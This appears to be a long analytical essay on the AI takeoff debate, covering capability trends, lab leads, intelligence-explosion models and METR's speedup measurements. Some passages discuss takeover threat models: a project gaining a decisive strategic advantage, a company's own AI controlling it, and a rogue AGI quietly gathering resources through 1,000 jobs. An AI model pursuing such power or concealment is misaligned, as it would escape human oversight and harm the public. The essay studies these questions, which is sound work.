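Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. This differs from one common reading of the scaling laws, in which AI improves because companies buy more computation, so progress should be about as smooth as their spending. Kaplan also writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is at most 40 times what Google used for PaLM in 2022, and by the 2020 scaling law, 40 times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 17%.

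Kaplan's figures also show that loss does not fully determine ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss cannot measure its effect.

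Pretraining itself improved through better data and model design as well as more computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given result 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. These proportions may differ for commercial models, since the experiments were run at a tiny fraction of their scale.

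The 2020 scaling law described how much models would improve with more computation if the method stayed the same. Hoffmann and colleagues improved the method within two years, so progress has not come from computation alone. Computation still matters a great deal, partly because researchers need it to test new methods, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But gradualists cannot infer smooth progress from smooth growth in spending on chips unless algorithmic progress also consists of many modest improvements that companies adopt as they find them.

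Companies do not always adopt improvements straight away. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026 because unused improvements had piled up. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a similar danger in Pachocki's suggestion that companies agree on limits to pretraining. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held, and a company that later broke it could catch up very quickly. The first model to use those methods could be a large jump even though the research had been gradual.

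### What each side can claim

Broad capability measures favour the gradualists. Since 2020, no model has leapt years ahead on the ECI or METR's time horizons. Reasoning models, the nearest thing to a decisive new idea, produced a modest jump followed by faster improvement. Someone following these measures could have roughly anticipated how capable the next year's models would be.

People who expect a sudden takeoff can answer that the trend gave warning but understated how fast capabilities would grow. A forecast made in March 2025 from METR's seven-month doubling time would have underestimated the time horizons of November 2026 by a factor of nearly four. Broad averages also did not predict when a model would pass a particular test, and a single dangerous ability could arrive just as unpredictably. A high average does not guarantee broad competence either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable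 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models with the highest ECI scores still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The steepening is weak evidence for either view over the other. Christiano expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the work of improving AI, so shorter doubling times fit his account. Yudkowsky had no firm view of how fast AI would improve before it could rebuild itself, and he expected the sudden jump after that point. The record since 2020 is evidence against the prediction that AI would jump straight from weak to very powerful, but it cannot rule out a jump at a level that no public model has reached.

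## How far ahead the leading AI projects are

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI project would leave the others behind, but no project was close enough to AGI to have a measurable lead. By 2026 several companies were releasing comparable models every few months, and outside groups were testing them on the same tasks. The results show how far apart the companies are, at least in their public models.

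### The distance between rivals

The leading companies are very close together. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI, according to Hong. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models from both companies scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. That three-point gap is about eleven weeks of progress at the average rate since 2024.

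The leading company also changes. In Epoch AI's table of scores from spring 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead in February and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed it in March, though by much less than the margin of error. The leader can also depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was three points better than GPT-6 Astra at software engineering, while Astra held the record in mathematics.

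*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. The best of them come from Chinese companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

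In cybersecurity the gap is wider. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, with earlier closed models and found a lag of six to seven months. Both figures are at or below the lower end of Amodei's May estimate of six to twelve months for China in the most dangerous cyber abilities, reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

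Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, so open models have not been catching up steadily.

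### What narrows the gap and what widens it

AI projects that are behind benefit from methods that others have already shown to work. In 2023 Meta's open model Llama 2 scored about half as high as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a combined measure from the research firm SemiAnalysis. By December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had almost exactly matched GPT-4o. The newsletter Interconnects attributes DeepSeek's R1 to the company's speed in adopting reasoning models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 to good work in known areas such as data, algorithms and training environments. Researchers also take what they know to new employers, as when a group left OpenAI and started Anthropic.

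Companies can also train a model on a rival's answers, which is called *distillation*. In 2026 American laboratories and security agencies acted against the practice, and for two months Chinese companies released no new flagship models. Many people concluded that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after the defences were in place, and reports a claim by its developer, Moonshot, that the gains came from the company's own designs. The timing doesn't rule out distillation, because Moonshot could have collected the answers earlier or found a way around the defences. But imitation alone would not easily take a model past the ones it copied. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points, behind Anthropic's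 Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53.

Chips are harder to copy than methods. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely, say unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). That alone could make its lag much longer than three months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed laboratories may be able to train directly on user feedback, which developers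 of downloadable models cannot easily collect.

The true gap may also be larger than the public one because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. He measures Ergo's lag from the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic had given selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, in April. If the two Claude models were equally good, Ergo was seven or eight months behind rather than six. Outsiders cannot make this correction for unannounced models.

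### What a three-month lead is worth

A lead in months says little about a lead in ability unless we also know how fast ability is growing. If ability doubles at regular intervals and the rival stays the same number of months behind, the leader's advantage is

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Ability doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 1.4 times |
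| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

The middle row uses METR's latest doubling time for time horizons. At that rate, when the leader can complete 27-hour tasks, a rival three months behind can complete 15-hour ones. That lead is commercially useful, but it is hard to see how it would let anyone dominate the world.

Christiano thought that even a project with a thousandfold advantage would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and an eightfold advantage is far below that. A thousandfold advantage requires about ten doublings, or a lead of ten years, three years or ten months at the three rates in the table. The comparison is rough because time horizons don't measure economic or military power. But it shows how a lead that looks harmless in 2026 could become dangerous later, without getting longer, if the doublings speed up.

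### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoff

People who expected a gradual takeoff often expected power to stay divided. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for example, thought a slow takeoff was more likely to leave many competing actors, because developers would license their systems and rivals would have time to catch up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

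He began with military history, arguing that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of thirty years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about ten-to-one odds of beating the entire world of 1910. This is generous to Germany, which would soon have run short of fuel and parts in a world not equipped to supply them. But new warships and aircraft did often make older ones nearly useless within a few decades. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is a hundred times faster.

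Critics told Kokotajlo that one project could pull far ahead only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. He answered with a model in which every project can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. If there are 900 public discoveries, and the leader has 100 secret ones and its nearest rival has 80, the leader can use 1,000 and the rival 980. The leader is ahead even though it made only a small share of the discoveries. Because it has more to build on, it also makes new ones slightly faster.

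Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because human spies would still need time to work their way into organisations. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also thought investors could support a secretive project for about five years, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind through heavy losses.

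In his main scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales reduce the lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach his thirty-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

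### Why he withdrew it

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival makes 100 a year, so it is three years behind. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rival makes 1,000 a year and can catch up in less than four months. By Kokotajlo's rule, the leader would now need to be three years ahead, or 3,000 discoveries. Faster progress has shortened both the necessary lead and the actual one tenfold, so the leader is no closer to dominating the world.

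He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each project makes all its own discoveries, the cars stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, but the distance between them grows. If 90% of each project's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, so the distance grows only a little and the gap in time shrinks. The outcome depends largely on how much of its progress the leader makes in-house, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about in 2008. Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument but still thought one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

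The recorded lags are a rough test of whether followers get most of their progress from the same public discoveries as the leaders. If they do, their lag in months should have shrunk as AI sped up. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. Meanwhile METR's doubling time fell from about four and a half months to 3.6, so the leaders' advantage rose from at most 1.6 times to about 2.2 times. But in AISI's cybersecurity results, the middle of the range for the lag fell from eight months to five and a half, which more than offsets the faster progress. The evidence is mixed, and it covers followers with open models rather than the leaders' closest rivals, which are roughly level with them.

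Another objection is that the trailing projects could form a coalition and deny the leader their technology. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than an ordinary trade embargo because AI research depends on a few talented people talking to one another. That reply is weaker now that research also depends on huge numbers of chips, which governments can withhold.

A secretive project also loses the income from selling its discoveries, and may fall behind rivals that sell theirs. But AI companies have largely avoided this problem by selling access to their models while keeping the weights and methods secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have earned tens of billions of dollars this way, although rivals with access to a model can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation.

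Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this could take less and less time as progress sped up, but he did not expect a company to do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and political campaigns, and that the company's own AI might already control the company. A modest lead in persuasion or hacking could matter more than a large economic lead.

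### Who was right in 2008

The evidence so far supports Hanson's prediction of a distributed takeoff more than Yudkowsky's prediction of a local one. Several companies share the lead, and followers reach their level within months. The leaders are few and fairly secretive, which Yudkowsky thought would favour a local takeoff, but their systems are so similar that methods that work for one company usually work for another. Hanson expected more trade and less unauthorised copying than there has been, but he was right that a leader would struggle to keep its gains to itself. This conclusion is provisional because Yudkowsky's forecast was mainly about an AI that produces most of its own progress, and no public model clearly does this yet.

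Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on general versus specialised systems. Hanson expected powerful AI to combine many tools from many firms, but buyers now choose among a few general models for very different kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. They did not set out to compare these models with specialised systems, but general-purpose language models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad a year after DeepMind's specialised systems narrowly missed it.

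Some specialisation remains. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but consider it bad at software engineering. Interconnects predicts that cheap open models built for particular fields will take over more repetitive work, and an investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. This would divide the market mostly by price, with general models still used for the hardest work.

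Hanson was also partly right that content matters more than architecture, since better data saved more computation than better model design in Patel and Han's experiments. But he expected that content to be spread across many firms' products, whereas a few companies have put it into single models.

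## AI that speeds up AI research: models and measurements from 2023 to 2026

Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff because he thought an AI would produce most of its own progress. In 2013 he could only sketch the curves such an AI might follow. From 2023 several researchers tried to quantify them. They adapted economists' models of how research effort produces better technology, replacing some or all of the human researchers with AI. Whether AI fooms in these models depends on a few quantities that people can try to estimate from past research, such as how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

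### Three years from partial to full automation

In a report that Open Philanthropy published in January 2023, Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts only if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year and the world has enough chips to replace everyone who does it. AI at the 20% mark would be well short of AGI, but it could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

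Like Cotra, Davidson ranked AI systems by the effective computation used to train them. He guessed that AGI would need about 10,000 times as much as the 20% system, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times as much was possible. His evidence was thin. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and he guessed that AI might need two more steps of that size, which suggests a gap of about 100,000 times. A comparison of brain size and intelligence suggests a gap of only about 100 times.

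The time it takes to cross the gap depends on how fast three things grow:

effective computation = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If people did all the research, Davidson expected the product to grow a little over threefold a year, so crossing the gap would take about eight years. A more detailed simulation with extra bottlenecks raised this to 12 years, and letting AI do part of the research cut it to five. Across 10,000 runs of the simulation with different inputs, the median was just under three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 10 months to 12.5 years.

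Partial automation raises output in two ways. If AI takes over half the tasks in a field, people can spend all their time on the other half, which doubles output as long as AI keeps up. AI can also do much more of its half than people did, which partly makes up for the limited human work on the rest. Davidson's best guess is that automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³.

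| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The smaller figure is the limit Häggström had in mind when he wrote that speeding up 90% of research could make research as a whole at most ten times as fast. Davidson applied the same rule to AI research as to the economy, which is why his takeoff accelerates.

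He expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. Alexander quotes a sample calculation on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose it takes 100 times as much work by the time AGI arrives, or 4 million researcher-years. A tenth of the computers that trained the AGI could run 100 million copies of it, because training takes far more computation than running. The copies would double the software's quality in about two weeks if they could share the work perfectly, but the calculation gives about a month.

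### What the result depends on

The two most important inputs are how much effective computation AGI needs and how large the gap is. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for AGI from about 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. The next most important inputs are how much research speeds up when more people work on it at once, how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work.

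A wider gap makes takeoff slower but can bring AGI sooner. If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap means that useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to help with research. Raemon made the same argument about smooth takeoffs, but without using a model.

Alexander tried different inputs and found that an explosion would not happen if extra researchers hardly helped, or if the work AI can't do held back nearly everything else. He thought neither assumption fitted what economists had observed, but past observations might not apply to something as unusual as 100 million AI researchers.

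Davidson agreed with Christiano that progress would probably be continuous, but argued that it could still be very fast. In his median case, world output is doubling every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 2.4 years when it is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. If we interpolate between these figures, output grows by roughly 80% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires a full doubling in four years, so the median case narrowly counts as fast. Real output would probably speed up later than this, because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI.

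Davidson's model cannot settle the dispute with Yudkowsky because it assumes that abilities improve continuously as effective computation grows. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a jump around human level equal to more than ten years of progress, but he based that estimate on his judgment of the arguments for a jump, not on the simulation.

### When software improvement accelerates

Many sceptics argued that hardware would hold back any intelligence explosion, because chips take years to design and manufacture. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, examines what would happen if AI did all the research and the stock of chips stayed fixed. In a *software intelligence explosion*, better software alone would make AI progress faster and faster.

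A feedback loop does not guarantee accelerating progress. As Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* points out, each doubling must take less time than the one before, even though it is twice as large. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies need a month and a half, so progress speeds up.

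They summarise the condition with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 2, each software doubling takes about 1.41 times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, each software doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so twice as many researchers need twice as long.

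| Months for each doubling | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6 | 48 |
| All later ones together | 5.1 | no limit | no limit |

At *r* = 2 the doublings take about 20 months in total, at which point the formula reaches infinity. In practice *r* would fall as software approached the best that the chips allow, so progress would slow before then. Ord's exponent, which determines whether growth is steady or reaches infinity, equals 1 when *r* is 1.

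These times assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, drop this assumption. In their model, each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, where *p* is lower if researchers get in one another's way or have to wait for computers. The table above uses a *p* of 1, but their median assumptions imply about 0.3. At *r* = 2, each doubling then takes 0.9 times as long as the last, and the limit rises from 20 months to about five years. A lower *p* makes any acceleration much more gradual, but doesn't change whether progress accelerates.

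### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Forethought collected several estimates by Epoch AI, with central figures of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard planning method), 1.6 for how much data game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson guessed 1 to 4 for AI software, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

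Davidson and Houlden started from the image-recognition figure and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Companies improve models further after pretraining | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to find new methods on | 1.7 |
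| Software research gets harder by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is only slightly above 1, and most of the adjustments are guesses. The first doubles *r*, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of how productivity varies among people. Without it, the other four would lower *r* to about 0.6, and progress would slow. Davidson and Houlden account for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

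The data behind the first row are also weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree so much because all the estimates so far rest on flawed data and models. It is unclear, for example, whose work to count. If university researchers helped improve AI software and their numbers grew more slowly than companies' staff, including them lowers the estimated growth in total research and raises the estimate of *r*.

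Software progress could still be fast for a year even if *r* is low. Davidson and Houlden modelled AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimated that this would immediately make software progress about eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. If software had been doubling every three months, it would then double every 11 days before any further acceleration.

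They concluded that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about 20% of more than ten. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. They credited half of past progress to software and half to chips, so software alone would have to make six years of its usual progress to match three years of both.

Their most speculative input was how much software could improve before reaching its limits, and they estimated between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times. They list Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as doubting that an explosion would last beyond the first tenfold improvement.

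### Experiments need chips

The main objection is that researchers improve AI by running experiments, and experiments need chips. As Alexander describes the sceptics' view, the first few thousand AI researchers do everything that doesn't need a long training run or a new chip factory, and the rest sit idle. Past software progress came while computing power was growing fast, and researchers may have found many easy improvements because each new generation of machines was larger than the last.

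Forethought gives several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computation. A huge number of automated researchers could check each experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little computation, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

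Eth and Davidson accept that these workarounds could be slower than having more chips, though it is hard to say how much slower. AI researchers interviewed for the "AI 2027" forecasts thought that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their progress by 40%. In the simple research model that Davidson and Houlden use, the same cut would slow progress by 68%. The interview estimate draws on practical experience, but none of the researchers had run a laboratory with 900 times as much labour and no extra chips.

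New models also take months to train, so AI systems doing research could be left waiting for their successors. Forethought replies that a company can use part of each efficiency improvement to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could train the next model with ten times as much effective computation in a third of the time. This works only if efficiency improves enough to make models both larger and faster to train, so training time would delay an intelligence explosion and might prevent one.

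### Measuring how much AI helps

The first careful measurement was a METR trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

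METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less. Both figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The first trial tested the tools of early 2025 on projects the programmers knew extremely well, so it is weak evidence about AI laboratories in late 2026. But it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

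A programmer's speed is also only one part of research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure how much research as a whole has sped up. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the yearly gain in this score rose from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025.

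METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

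METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup by October 2026, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speedup may be smaller on work that needs judgment.

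Anthropic's estimates were similar. In August 2026, the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

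The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic would meet it when progress was twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI was a plausible cause. Before METR's report came out, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's study, concluded that Anthropic already had. METR's more cautious *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, though its range extends well above it. The figure of 1.4 for all developers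 would put Anthropic much further below the threshold.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The best-known forecast built on this kind of model is "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates programming early in 2027 and uses the resulting AI to reach superintelligence by about the end of the year. In the forecasts behind the scenario, AI takes about eight months to go from matching the best programmers to being far better than any human at AI research, then another five months to become superintelligent in every field. Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation gave a 20% chance of an explosion faster than this.

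The blogger titotal objected in June 2025 to the curve behind some of the dates. In one version, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting length. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumed 10% reduction. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later called this reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, because people disagree about how sharply the trend should bend and so reach vastly different dates.

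In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. They estimated in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. One exception was the gap between leading companies, which bears on whether takeoff will be local. The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, but the top American companies were within about two months of one another.

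The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back during 2025. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. By then the group preferred to forecast by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. This method assumes that the part of the speedup above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so programmers who are 1.5 times as fast with AI become twice as fast and then three times as fast.

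METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, the result of crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. Their scenario had placed that speedup about five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026.

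Speeding up total AI progress 1.7-fold would take much more than a 1.7-fold gain in each researcher's productivity. In Davidson and Houlden's model, software accounts for half of progress, so it would have to improve 2.4 times as fast. Researchers would have to think nearly six times as fast to achieve this, because experiments also need chips.

The group then forecast when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than replace its AI researchers with the best people in the world. The group's forecasting methods gave different dates.

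| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect such an AI in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than the top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

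The four methods in the table share much of their evidence, so their apparent agreement is weaker support than four independent results would be. Two rely directly on Anthropic's figures or METR's analysis of those figures, and employees' reports are the kind of evidence that proved misleading in the 2025 trial. If the true speedup at Anthropic is 1.4, as in METR's comparison with all developers, and AI caused 80% of it, AI has made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. That is close to the 1.2 that the authors assumed for May 2026 in another version of their model, and it would remove much of the reason for the new dates. The figure would be lower still if Anthropic was catching up with an earlier change at OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects.

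A second difficulty, which better data from Anthropic would not remove, is that progress speeds up while AI is taking over a growing share of research, whether *r* is above or below 1. By Davidson's rule, automating half the tasks at least doubles the rate of research for a time. The speedup of 2026 is therefore good evidence that AI is doing more of the work, but it does not show what will happen once AI does all of it.

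Software could improve dramatically even if *r* is below 1. Forethought works through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in ten months even though progress keeps slowing.

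## How the disputants redefined the disagreement after 2021

By 2025, people who had followed the dispute for years disagreed even about whether takeoff had begun. Some thought the gradualists had largely won. In a discussion under Shlegeris's short posts, one participant argued that takeoff was under way, but in a form nobody had modelled. The participant said people used to think of takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence. But software that is not AGI now has abilities most people once thought only AGI could have, and it already makes programmers and mathematicians more productive.

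Another participant answered that takeoff in Christiano's sense had not started, because world output had not doubled in four years and AI had no visible effect on it. Nobody could yet know, then, whether takeoff would be slow. If it had started, the participant added, Christiano would have to call it fast, because he had expected weaker AI to transform the world before the most powerful AI arrived.

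The second participant is right about Christiano's test. But Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the years before takeoff, and we now have some evidence from those years. Each of the main disputants has revised something since 2021, though not always a belief about takeoff.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been wrong to expect AI to take almost no time to go from seeming as smart as a village idiot to seeming as smart as Einstein. He did not retract his earlier claim that there is a vast range of possible ability above Einstein. So he changed his mind about the human range, where people still do most of the research, but not about what happens above it.

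Language models have also made him less sure how a dangerous AI would behave. In July 2025, the newsletter *AI #123* reports, he suggested that an early rogue AGI might earn money by holding one job at each of 1,000 companies. He would once have been certain that any superintelligence could find a better way, but language models' odd balance of abilities had made him doubt it. This helps the gradualists a little, because people are more likely to notice an AI that has to build up its resources through ordinary jobs.

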